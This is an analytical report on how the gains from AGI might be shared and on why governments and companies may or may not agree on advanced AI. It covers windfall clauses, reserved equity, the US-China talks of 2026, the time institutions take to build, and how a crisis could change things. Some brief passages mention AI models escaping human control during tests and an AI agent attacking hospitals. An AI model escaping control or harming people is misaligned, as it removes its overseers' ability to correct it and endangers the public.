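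Bostrom gives a more extravagant example. If one person ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1 per cent of them, everyone now alive could have about ten solar systems.

Compromise would be harder if wealth could buy longer life, an exception Bostrom allows for. If a fixed sum always bought one more year of healthy life, and welfare rose in proportion to wealth, each rival in the example would want at least half of the total. Two rivals who each put their own chances of winning at 60 per cent couldn't agree on any split, because each would want at least 60 per cent. They would still have a reason to cooperate if racing might kill them both.

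Governments have a similar problem with military power, because an army's strength depends on the size of the opposing army. Bostrom also suspects that the prospect of future generosity won't comfort anyone who fears losing the race, and he expects a visible shareholding to be more reassuring.

### Four mechanisms

| Mechanism | Who pays | Who receives | When | What makes it binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
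| Windfall clause | Companies with extreme profits | People and causes that a distributor chooses | After profits pass a threshold | A contract with the distributor |
| Worldwide shareholding | The company, from its profits | Anyone who bought shares | As the shares gain value or pay dividends | Property law and influential co-owners |
| Reserved equity | The project, from its profits | Countries in good standing | When the project makes a profit | A treaty |
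| Cheap access | The project | States that forgo frontier training | When a model is ready | Mutual interest, while it lasts |

**The windfall clause.** Companies would promise now to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformation of the economy could produce them. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose rates that rise like those of an income tax:

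| Profits as a share of world output | Portion the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion. It owes 1 per cent of its profits between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, which is $24 billion, and 20 per cent of its profits above that, which is $464 billion. The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits. Shared among 10 billion people, that would be about $49 each for the year.

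A company in 2019 could have made this promise cheaply, because such profits were unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues assume a 1 per cent chance and put the expected cost at about $650 million at the time, though their stated assumptions seem to give nearer $1 billion. American company directors must act in the company's interest, but courts judge a gift by what the directors could expect when they promised it, so a low expected cost also makes the promise easier to defend legally. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which later earned him more than $5.3 billion. A company that thought extreme profits were 20 per cent likely would face 20 times the expected cost, so the best time to ask for such a promise may already have passed.

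A tax could raise the same money, but governments usually spend tax revenue on their own citizens. Money from the clause could go to people anywhere, and the clause needs only the companies' consent. The Future of Life Institute's *A new economic institution design for the age of AI* suggests paying the money into a fund that everyone on Earth would have a share in.

A pledge might also weaken the race dynamic. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a winner that gives part of the prize to good causes. If its rivals value those causes, they mind losing less. In the earlier race model, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 would raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.4 if a pledge cut enmity from 1 to 0.5. The pledge would have less effect if the money went to causes the rivals disliked.

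MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI would reserve 10 per cent of its equity for countries in good standing. It would divide half of this equally among them and half in proportion to population. If n countries qualify and one of them has a fraction p of their combined population, that country would receive 5%/n + 5% × p.

If 150 countries are eligible, a country with 1 per cent of their combined population gets 0.033 per cent from the half divided equally and 0.05 per cent from the half divided by population, about 0.083 per cent in total. If the project is worth $10 trillion, this stake is worth $8.3 billion. The table assumes that the 150 countries have a combined population of 7 billion.

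| Population of the country | Share of the project | Value | Value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 0.034% | $3.4 billion | $4,800 |
| 70 million | 0.083% | $8.3 billion | $119 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.03% | $103 billion | $74 |

The equal half greatly favours small countries. A formula based only on population would give everyone about $143, which would be fairer to individuals but give small states less reason to cooperate. These figures are the value of the shares, not an annual income. If the project paid out 5 per cent of its value each year, the country of 70 million would receive about $420 million, or $6 per person.

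**Worldwide shareholding.** Under Bostrom's open global investment, a country's stake in the AGI company is whatever its people and government buy. If the company were worth $10 trillion and citizens of the same country owned 0.01 per cent of it, their shares would be worth $1 billion, or $14 per person, and most would probably belong to the rich. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. The same stake in the AGI company would be worth $150 billion, or about $27,000 for each Norwegian.

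A poorer government could match the reserved stake by buying 0.083 per cent of the company early. At a valuation of $1 trillion, that would cost about $830 million. The government would bear the loss if the company failed, whereas the reserved shares would be free. But to receive the reserved shares, a country would have to give up the right to train its own frontier models, which buying shares doesn't require.

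**Cheap access.** Forethought also proposes letting countries in good standing buy restricted access to the project's models cheaply and trade in AI products. Price alone can keep people out. In January 2025, a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Dennis and colleagues suggest charging less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do, though users in richer countries might disguise their location to pay the lower price. About a third of the world's people also lack reliable internet access, so a discount would do little for them without investment in networks and electricity.

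Access could still be worth more than shares. If income per person in the country of 70 million were $3,000 and AI raised output by 2 per cent, the country would gain $4.2 billion a year, ten times as much as its reserved shares would pay. Much of this gain might come without a special agreement, since AI prices have fallen quickly and companies want customers. Bostrom expects that if several developers compete, customers will receive part of what would otherwise be profit. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish this passive spread through markets from deliberate sharing. The case for deliberate sharing is strongest where markets spread the benefits slowly or the project has a monopoly.

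Wider access also increases the danger of misuse. Someone who uses a model over the internet can't remove its safeguards as easily as someone who has the weights, and the project can block a dangerous customer. Sharing access is therefore safer than sharing the weights, but it leaves the recipient dependent on the project.

### Do larger collaborations share more?

Bostrom argues that members give up less by sharing as membership grows. The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that members will want to share. MacAskill's nine founding countries have about 9 per cent of the world's population, so they would have to give away up to 91 per cent of the gains for everyone to benefit equally, while the plan reserves 10 per cent.

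A national project could give outsiders more than the $143 average from MacAskill's reserved shares. If the United States owned a $10 trillion project and gave 20 per cent of it to the rest of the world, nearly 8 billion people would receive about $250 each. But American voters would have to agree, and in 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries met the United Nations target of spending 0.7 per cent of national income on foreign aid. If the United States gave away 0.7 per cent of the project, outsiders would receive $70 billion, or about $9 each.

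A project open to the whole world might still exclude some people from its benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues want their global consortium to distribute benefits equitably "among participating member states". A country whose rulers refused to join would get nothing, although its citizens might have had no part in the decision. If every country joined, the project could give everyone an equal share, but whether it did would depend on its distribution formula. An equal share of a $10 trillion project would be worth about $1,200 per person.

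### Keeping the promise after AGI

Before it has AGI, a developer may need other countries' chips, customers and restraint, so it has a reason to promise them a share of the benefits. Once it has AGI, it may no longer need any of these, and keeping the promise means giving up much more.

OpenAI changed a promise of this kind before any windfall arrived. In 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and said anything above the cap would go to its non-profit parent. Dennis and colleagues noted reports that the company planned to abandon this model to attract investors. It did so in October 2025, and the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares instead. The foundation gains more from ordinary success under the new terms, but it no longer has a claim to nearly everything above the caps. In March 2026 it pledged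 $1 billion in grants over a year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*), or about 12 cents for each person in the world.

A contract would have been harder to change. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), the longer version of the windfall proposal, makes the distributor a party to the agreement, so it could sue a company that didn't pay. The company might still hide its profits through accounting tricks, so the earlier version would have the company make small payments as it approached the windfall level, to test the arrangement before large sums were involved. But a contract depends on courts, and the company's own government could override the courts.

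MacAskill's reserved equity depends on a treaty, and countries could lose it by losing their good standing. The members decide this by a two-thirds vote, which the founders can win without any other state, so the founders alone could take away a country's shares. The treaty would be more credible if an independent court made this decision, or if a country kept the shares it had already earned and lost only future ones.

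People who already own shares are in a better position than people who have only a pledge that benefits will be shared later. To withhold the benefits from shareholders, a government would have to seize their shares, and the influential investors Bostrom describes would lose money if it did. This mainly protects small shareholders whose interests match those of powerful ones, because a government could confiscate one poor country's shares and leave everyone else's alone.

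Cheap access to the project's AI is the easiest benefit to withdraw. It works well as an exchange while both sides can stop cooperating. The project can cut off a country that starts frontier training, and the country can resume training if it loses access. After a few years, the country may have fallen too far behind to resume. Dennis and colleagues warn that by then it may rely on the AI for public services, so the supplier could demand other concessions by threatening to withdraw it.

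Recipients can reduce these risks by asking for some of the benefits, such as cash, power stations or data centres on their own territory, before they give up frontier training. If a project with a $1 trillion budget paid 2 per cent of it into a fund abroad as it spent the money, outsiders would have $20 billion even if the project later broke every other promise. This is much less than the $1 trillion the reserved shares might be worth, but a country that doubts it will receive those shares may prefer it.

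## Would governments and companies agree to it?

Distrust, unwillingness and lack of time are the three obstacles to an agreement on advanced AI, and each needs a different remedy. A distrustful country may refuse to sign a treaty because it doubts it will ever receive its promised share of the benefits. An unwilling government or company would rather go on alone.

### Unwillingness, distrust and lack of time

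Suppose two countries each choose between restraint and racing. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each of them, and a race is worth 4. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. Mutual restraint is the best outcome for each country, so both would prefer an agreement. But if a country believes the other will keep its word with probability p, it expects 10p from restraint and 8p + 4(1 − p) from racing, so it will hold back only if p is more than two thirds. Inspections could help by raising p.

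Now suppose racing against a restrained rival is worth 12. Racing is then the better choice whatever the value of p, so the country is unwilling to agree, and inspections alone won't change that. It would agree only if it came to fear the race more or received something in return for giving it up.

The main obstacle to an allied project is the United States' unwillingness to give up sole control while it is ahead. The allies already share intelligence and could inspect one another's data centres without much suspicion. A national project needs the consent of fewer governments, but it still needs the agreement of the White House, which prefers to leave development to companies.

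Distrust does the most harm to an exclusive world project, because one hidden violator could undo everyone else's restraint. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built bombs, and North Korea signed it, left and built bombs too. According to the draft, a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. By that standard, a superintelligence treaty with the same record would be a failure.

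Lack of time affects a shared public laboratory the most. European governments like the idea and trust each other enough to try it, but they would have to found the laboratory, staff it and then catch up with companies that release new models every few months. Agreements between companies need the least time, although competition law limits what they can contain.

### Washington and Beijing

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026. That same week, President Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

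A day or two later the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the president's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". Both say its purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. On 29 September Trump said he did not want to work with President Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

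Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and let each side warn the other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. In Shenzhen, Trump told Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control and stifle" AI. He also called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Xi asked the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump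 Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". He didn't say what they would contain or give a timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. The governments have yet to decide which operations count as major, how much human involvement is enough and how anyone would check, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

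This rule covers how AI is used and leaves both countries free to develop whatever they like. Bessent said so, and added that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) had noted in September that each country sees the other as the source of the danger.

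Trump went from rejecting joint governance to promising joint guardrails in less than eight weeks, so his unwillingness may be less fixed than it sounds. But a position that changes so quickly is hard to rely on, and distrust may have replaced some of the unwillingness. Guo Shan, an economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, thinks talks on AI safety have become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She says Chinese officials see an internal fight in Washington and don't know whom to talk to.

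Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Beijing threatened countermeasures. A bill in Congress would also restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that this would probably cross a red line. These restrictions protect the American lead, but they give China a reason to believe that safety talks are a way of keeping it behind.

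The Democratic victory in November could help or hinder an agreement. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, wants Congress to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, so the new majority may be more willing than the president to restrain American companies. But William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects relations with China to become more "tit-for-tat" once the new Congress meets in January. Trump and Xi planned to meet once more in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

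Trump's policy on data centres is an obstacle even to a project that excludes China. In the speech in which he promised guardrails, he also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States and announced penalties for those that try. MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI would conflict with this policy because it would put half of its computing power in other founding states.

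### Other governments

By the end of 2026 two groups of states had formed around AI, one led from Beijing and the other from Washington.

At a conference in Shanghai in July, 29 states signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, an article on a popular technology site, lists China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Pakistan among the members. The organisation will be based in Shanghai, and its members intend to share knowledge, encourage research and develop common approaches to safety and technical standards. Xi told the conference that the benefits of AI should not belong to a few countries.

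In October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reports that they promised researchers more access to AI tools, data, computing and experimental facilities. They also backed new ways of funding science, such as prizes and rapid grants. Like the Genesis Mission, the declaration is about using AI for science. It does not create a joint developer or limit what anyone may train.

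Both lists show how far the world is from an allied project. Six of MacAskill's nine founders endorsed the Kyoto Vision, but Canada, Australia and the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, did not. None of the nine joined the Shanghai organisation. Indonesia and Kazakhstan belong to both groups, so joining one doesn't rule out joining the other. Endorsing the American declaration didn't guarantee access to American chips. Six weeks later, the US government began to require licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore and Indonesia, which had both endorsed it. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt.

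| Initiative | Who takes part | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Two states | Talk, and warnings once the channel works |
| Understanding on military AI | Two states | An unwritten rule on use |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 states | Talk and research, perhaps standards later |
| Kyoto Vision | 17 states | Access to AI for science |
| British call for a global pact | No signatories yet | Talk, with rules as the aim |
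| Call for an international AI agency | More than 30 political leaders | Talk, with rules as the aim |

None of these initiatives involves joint development of frontier models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports the British prime minister's call for a global pact. His support could make such a pact easier to negotiate, but it doesn't bind Google. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in November that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" to develop international frameworks.

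Countries without a leading developer could also make rules that don't need American consent. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed greater coordination and an international AI agency. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who suggest that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union could exert pressure by jointly restricting their markets to companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. These countries could also pool money for safety institutes, share testing facilities and agree on common limits before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

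This plan does not depend on Washington's willingness because each country can already regulate its own market. It would work best for models that companies want to sell everywhere. It would do less about models that a company keeps for its own research, or about accidents during tests, such as those in 2026 in which several companies lost control of their models. A company could delay its best model in those markets and wait for local businesses to complain. That pressure would be easier to resist across six large markets than in one, provided no government made a separate deal.

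### The companies and their employees

Companies have been more willing to accept common rules than to give up their separate projects. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, and six companies have signed the White House accord, but none has offered to train its next model with a rival. A company can follow common rules without sharing its customers or its best ideas, but it would have to share both in a merged project.

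Employees called for pacing before their chief executives did. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July 2026, two months before Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title. The letter has no legal force, but a company can't easily replace the people who understand its most advanced work. If many of them refused to work on a model they considered unsafe, their employer would have a commercial reason to seek an agreement. Employees have much less power over a foreign competitor.

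Senior managers have begun to issue similar warnings. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people. According to VOA, he called on AI researchers to depart from the "default path". Such a warning means little without a commitment, and his employer can ignore it if competitors press ahead. For some companies, distrust may therefore be a larger obstacle than unwillingness. If so, embedded evaluators would help more than another statement of concern.

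### How long it takes to build an institution

Even willing governments need time to agree on a text, ratify it and hire staff. The last column of the table shows when an institution would be ready if governments started in January 2027 and took as long as their predecessors.

| Precedent | Period measured | Time taken | Ready by |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC | From proposal to start of work | 10 months | November 2027 |
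| United Nations | From first draft talks to entry into force | 14 months | March 2028 |
| Intelsat, interim agreement | From the American law to signature | 2 years | January 2029 |
| CERN | From proposal to entry into force | 4¾ years | Late 2031 |
| Intelsat, permanent treaty | From the interim agreement to entry into force | 8½ years | Mid-2035 |
| ITER | From the first summit proposal to entry into force | 22 years | End of 2048 |

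The fast cases had advantages that an AI project would probably lack. EuroHPC used an existing legal form, the founders of the United Nations were wartime allies, and the United States could offer Intelsat's members a technology they could not otherwise get. ITER, whose first sponsors included the United States and the Soviet Union, suggests that joint projects between rivals can be slow, but governments were in no hurry to build an experimental fusion reactor.

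Whether there is enough time depends on when AGI arrives. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, who gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since shortened quickly, and many people now expect AGI within a decade. A few, including Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig in 2023, have argued that it has already arrived. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since a system that one author counts as general may still fail at much paid work.

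If AGI comes in 2047, an institution set up at the pace of any in the table except ITER would be ready at least eleven years early. If AGI comes in 2036, one that took as long as the permanent Intelsat treaty would be ready only just in time. If AGI is already here, governments will have to rely on existing institutions.

An agreement would have to be in force before AGI arrives, because allies can threaten to withhold chips only while the United States still needs them, and inspectors need time to learn their work. If AGI arrived at the start of 2033 and the agreement had to be in force two years earlier, a negotiation as long as CERN's should have begun in the spring of 2026. If a botnet took over the internet within 6 to 12 months, as Amodei fears, there would be time beforehand for agreements between companies and perhaps an incident channel, but very little else.

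AI itself might shorten the work. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and might allow countries to make binding commitments. But this help would come at the same time as the danger, and each government would have to trust the AI that monitored the other side.

### A convention that waits for a signal

MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes agreeing in advance to hold the negotiations when an intelligence explosion is approaching. In such an explosion, AI would improve AI so quickly that decades of progress might take only a few years. Technical benchmarks would define the threshold for starting the negotiations, and a panel of experts would confirm that a model had crossed it. The United States would then pause frontier development for one month and invite other nations to draft treaties on the problems ahead.

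The threshold has to come early enough that AI can't yet escape human control and no country has far more power than all the others. Under those conditions, a country that felt cheated could still steal model weights, refuse to supply equipment or, in the extreme case, threaten nuclear retaliation. The threshold also has to come late enough that politicians can see the change coming within their own terms of office, and that AI can help the delegates deliberate. There may be no moment that meets both conditions, because a model that can help draft a treaty may also be able to help build its own successor.

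One month is very short compared with the time it took to found the United Nations, when about 50 countries agreed under pressure on a charter that gave special rights to the strongest of them. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China drafted the outline at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington between August and October 1944. At Yalta the following February, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled how the Security Council would vote. The San Francisco conference opened on 25 April 1945, and delegates signed the charter 62 days later, on 26 June. It took effect on 24 October, after enough governments had ratified it.

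The San Francisco conference therefore took twice as long as MacAskill's convention would, although the great powers had already agreed on most of the text. Many smaller states fought the veto and lost, because the great powers would not join without it. In *Research note on the UN Charter*, van der Merwe and Hadshar tentatively conclude that a veto for the permanent members was close to inevitable. Their note rests on only 20 hours of work and no specialist has reviewed it, but the history supports them. The United States and China would probably also demand a veto over an AI treaty, and if delegates spent the convention's one month arguing about it, they would have no time for anything else.

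The longer the United States paused, the more of its lead it would lose. If American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, a one-month pause would use up a seventh of that lead, and a pause as long as the San Francisco conference would use up almost 30 per cent. A pause of 14 months, the time from Dumbarton Oaks until the charter took effect, would be twice as long as the lead. The United States would also lose more if the threshold came late. If AI had already made a rival's research five times faster, the rival would make five months of progress at today's pace during a one-month pause. The plan therefore depends on other countries pausing too and letting someone verify it.

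Governments could improve the plan by negotiating drafts before the convention, as they did at Dumbarton Oaks before founding the United Nations. If they had agreed on draft treaties, voting rules and inspection methods before the threshold was reached, a month might be enough to settle a few remaining disputes and sign interim rules. Those rules would need to take effect at once, because ratification could take months. Without this preparation, the convention would probably end with only a statement of principles.

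Forethought itself says it is unclear whether the enforcement and technical details would work in practice. The plan also needs an American promise that a later president would have to keep. Companies might avoid the benchmarks or argue that their model had not reached the threshold, and the experts might hesitate to start a pause that would cost billions of dollars. The convention would therefore mainly address the lack of time. It would help with distrust only if the pause could be verified, and it would do little about a government that preferred to race.

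### What a crisis would change

A crisis could make governments more willing to agree. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that deadly AI mistakes will keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". The events of 2026 partly fit this view. The American-Chinese dialogue began two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and Trump promised joint guardrails while technology outages in the United States were damaging him politically. But he had also just lost the midterm elections and wanted results from his trip, so nobody can tell how much the outages influenced him.

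Nuclear history has clearer examples. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted two conventions, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. They did not adopt a convention on the safety of the power stations themselves until 1994. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led within a year to a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a partial ban on nuclear tests. The superpowers did not respond to either crisis by building weapons together or handing them to an international authority.

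A rival's breakthrough can have the opposite effect. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, President Truman responded about five months later by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb. A Chinese model that suddenly overtook the American ones might have a similar effect now. So might a cyberattack by an AI agent, if the victim blamed the government of the country the agent came from.

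The earlier example with two countries shows why the kind of crisis matters. Suppose an accident convinces both that an all-out race is worth only 1 to them, down from 4. If racing against a restrained rival is still worth 8, each will hold back when p, its confidence that the other will do the same, is above one third, rather than two thirds as before. An accident that frightens everyone equally could therefore make an agreement possible with fairly weak inspections. But if the crisis also reveals a secret project and p falls to 0.2, both countries will race even though they fear a race more. A country that still values winning at 12 will race however much it trusts its rival, unless the accident also convinces it that the winner would suffer.

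An AI accident would probably improve the chances of agreement on warnings and common rules more than on joint development, which takes longer to organise and requires more trust. It might even make a national project more likely, if a frightened government took control of its own companies and classified their work. Draft rules and tested inspection methods are worth preparing in advance, as MacAskill recommends for a joint project, and would be useful even without a crisis.

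The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could matter most in the first hours. If an American agent attacked Chinese hospitals by accident, Beijing would have to decide whether it was under attack before investigators could establish what had happened. A prompt warning, with technical evidence and an offer to help stop the agent, would give Beijing a reason to wait.
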